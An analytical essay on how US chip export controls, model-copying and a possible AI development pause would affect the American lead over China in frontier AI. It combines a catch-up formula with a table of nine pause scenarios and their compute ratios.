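Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures in which no pause takes place. In one, Washington tightens controls on chips, chipmaking tools and rented compute and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through their outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China does not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes stay open and the American lead is a few months.

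Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, and ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses it of holding its views on China on faith. One study that Anthropic cites expects the United States to have about 11 times as much compute as China if controls tighten. The ratio is already 13 to 1, but China's measured lag in January 2026 was only seven months. In March, according to the Fudan article, the best American model was 2.7% ahead on Arena, a benchmark based on users' preferences. More chips alone have evidently not produced a one-year lead.

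Gan's model shows why. A leader that keeps moving at a steady speed ends up ahead of its follower by

(1 − r) / δ months

where r is the follower's own research speed as a fraction of the leader's, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by borrowing the leader's methods. China's compute implies that r is about 0.27. For the lead to be seven months, δ must then be about 0.10, close to the 0.106 that Gan chose for other reasons.

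Chip controls act mainly on r. Even if they stopped China's own research, the formula would give a lead of less than ten months, because borrowing would continue. The rate of borrowing would have to fall by about 40% for a lead of 12 months, and by about 70% for a lead of 24 months. The formula treats research and borrowing as independent, but Anthropic argues that companies also need chips to copy models effectively, which would give chip controls a larger effect than the formula does. The formula still supports Anthropic's view that controls on models matter as well as controls on chips, and it suggests that the November limits on rented compute will not produce the larger lead by themselves.

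The same calculation applies after a pause. If both countries restarted with equally capable models and China kept borrowing at today's rate, the American lead would return to about five months after a year and then approach seven. If the United States had 39 times China's compute instead of 13 times, the lead would settle at about eight months, and with 3 times it would settle at four. Widening the American lead in chips would therefore add little to the lead in models unless American companies also leaked less.

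During a pause, Chinese companies would have no new American models to copy, and after the restart a company could keep its first new models private. But if the agreement required researchers to publish their methods, as Plan A does, each side could borrow nearly all of the other's ideas, and the lead would shrink to the difference in how long each side took to use them.

### Nine cases

The table combines these results. It assumes that the pause starts in January 2027 and ends by agreement, that the ceiling is today's frontier, and that the chip-trade version gives China a fifth of new American supply. "Open" means that preparation would matter more than any hardware difference, except in the last row, where it means that the two countries' compute could be nearly equal.

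| Pause | US-to-China compute at the restart | First new frontier model | More training compute a year later | Later levels first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training only), six months | 13–19 to 1 | US | US | US |
| A, two years | 9–39 to 1 | Open | US | US |
| A, five years | 3–37 to 1 | Open | Probably US | Probably US |
| B (full freeze), six months | 13 to 1 | US | US | US |
| B, two years | 13–15 to 1 | Open | US | US |
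| B, five years | 13–18 to 1 | Open | US | US |
| C (chips flow), six months | About 7 to 1 | US | US | US |
| C, two years | 2.5–4.5 to 1 | Open | Probably US | Probably US |
| C, five years | 1.2–3.7 to 1 | Open | Open | Open |

The six-month rows have the best evidence, since nearly all the chips counted in them already exist or are in production. Their main weakness is the estimate of smuggled chips. Even if China had twice as many chips as estimated, the United States would still be far ahead.

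The five-year row for a training-only pause is much less reliable. Its range depends on whether Chinese memory makers learn to stack dies reliably and whether American companies can get power, and nobody can know either today. The figures for a long freeze are steadier, but only because they assume the freeze works. They also depend on failure rates for Ascend chips, which no one has published. Hidden memory, unfinished dies or a secret factory would matter more in a long freeze than in the other cases, because the legal stock would not be growing.

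The chip-trade rows are illustrations because they assume a quota of a fifth of supply, and nobody has drafted such a deal. The compute ratios follow directly from the quota, so a negotiator could calculate them for any other offer.

The column on training compute depends on how each country uses its chips as well as how many it has. Most of the world's AI compute serves customers or runs other businesses, and a government could redirect it to training. If Beijing devoted twice as large a share of its chips to frontier training as American companies did, China would have more training compute wherever the table shows an American lead below 2 to 1. At the restart, only the low end of the last row falls below that threshold. A year later, the low end of the five-year training-only row would also come close, because in the high case China's chip stock grows much faster than America's, which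 is held back by a power shortage.
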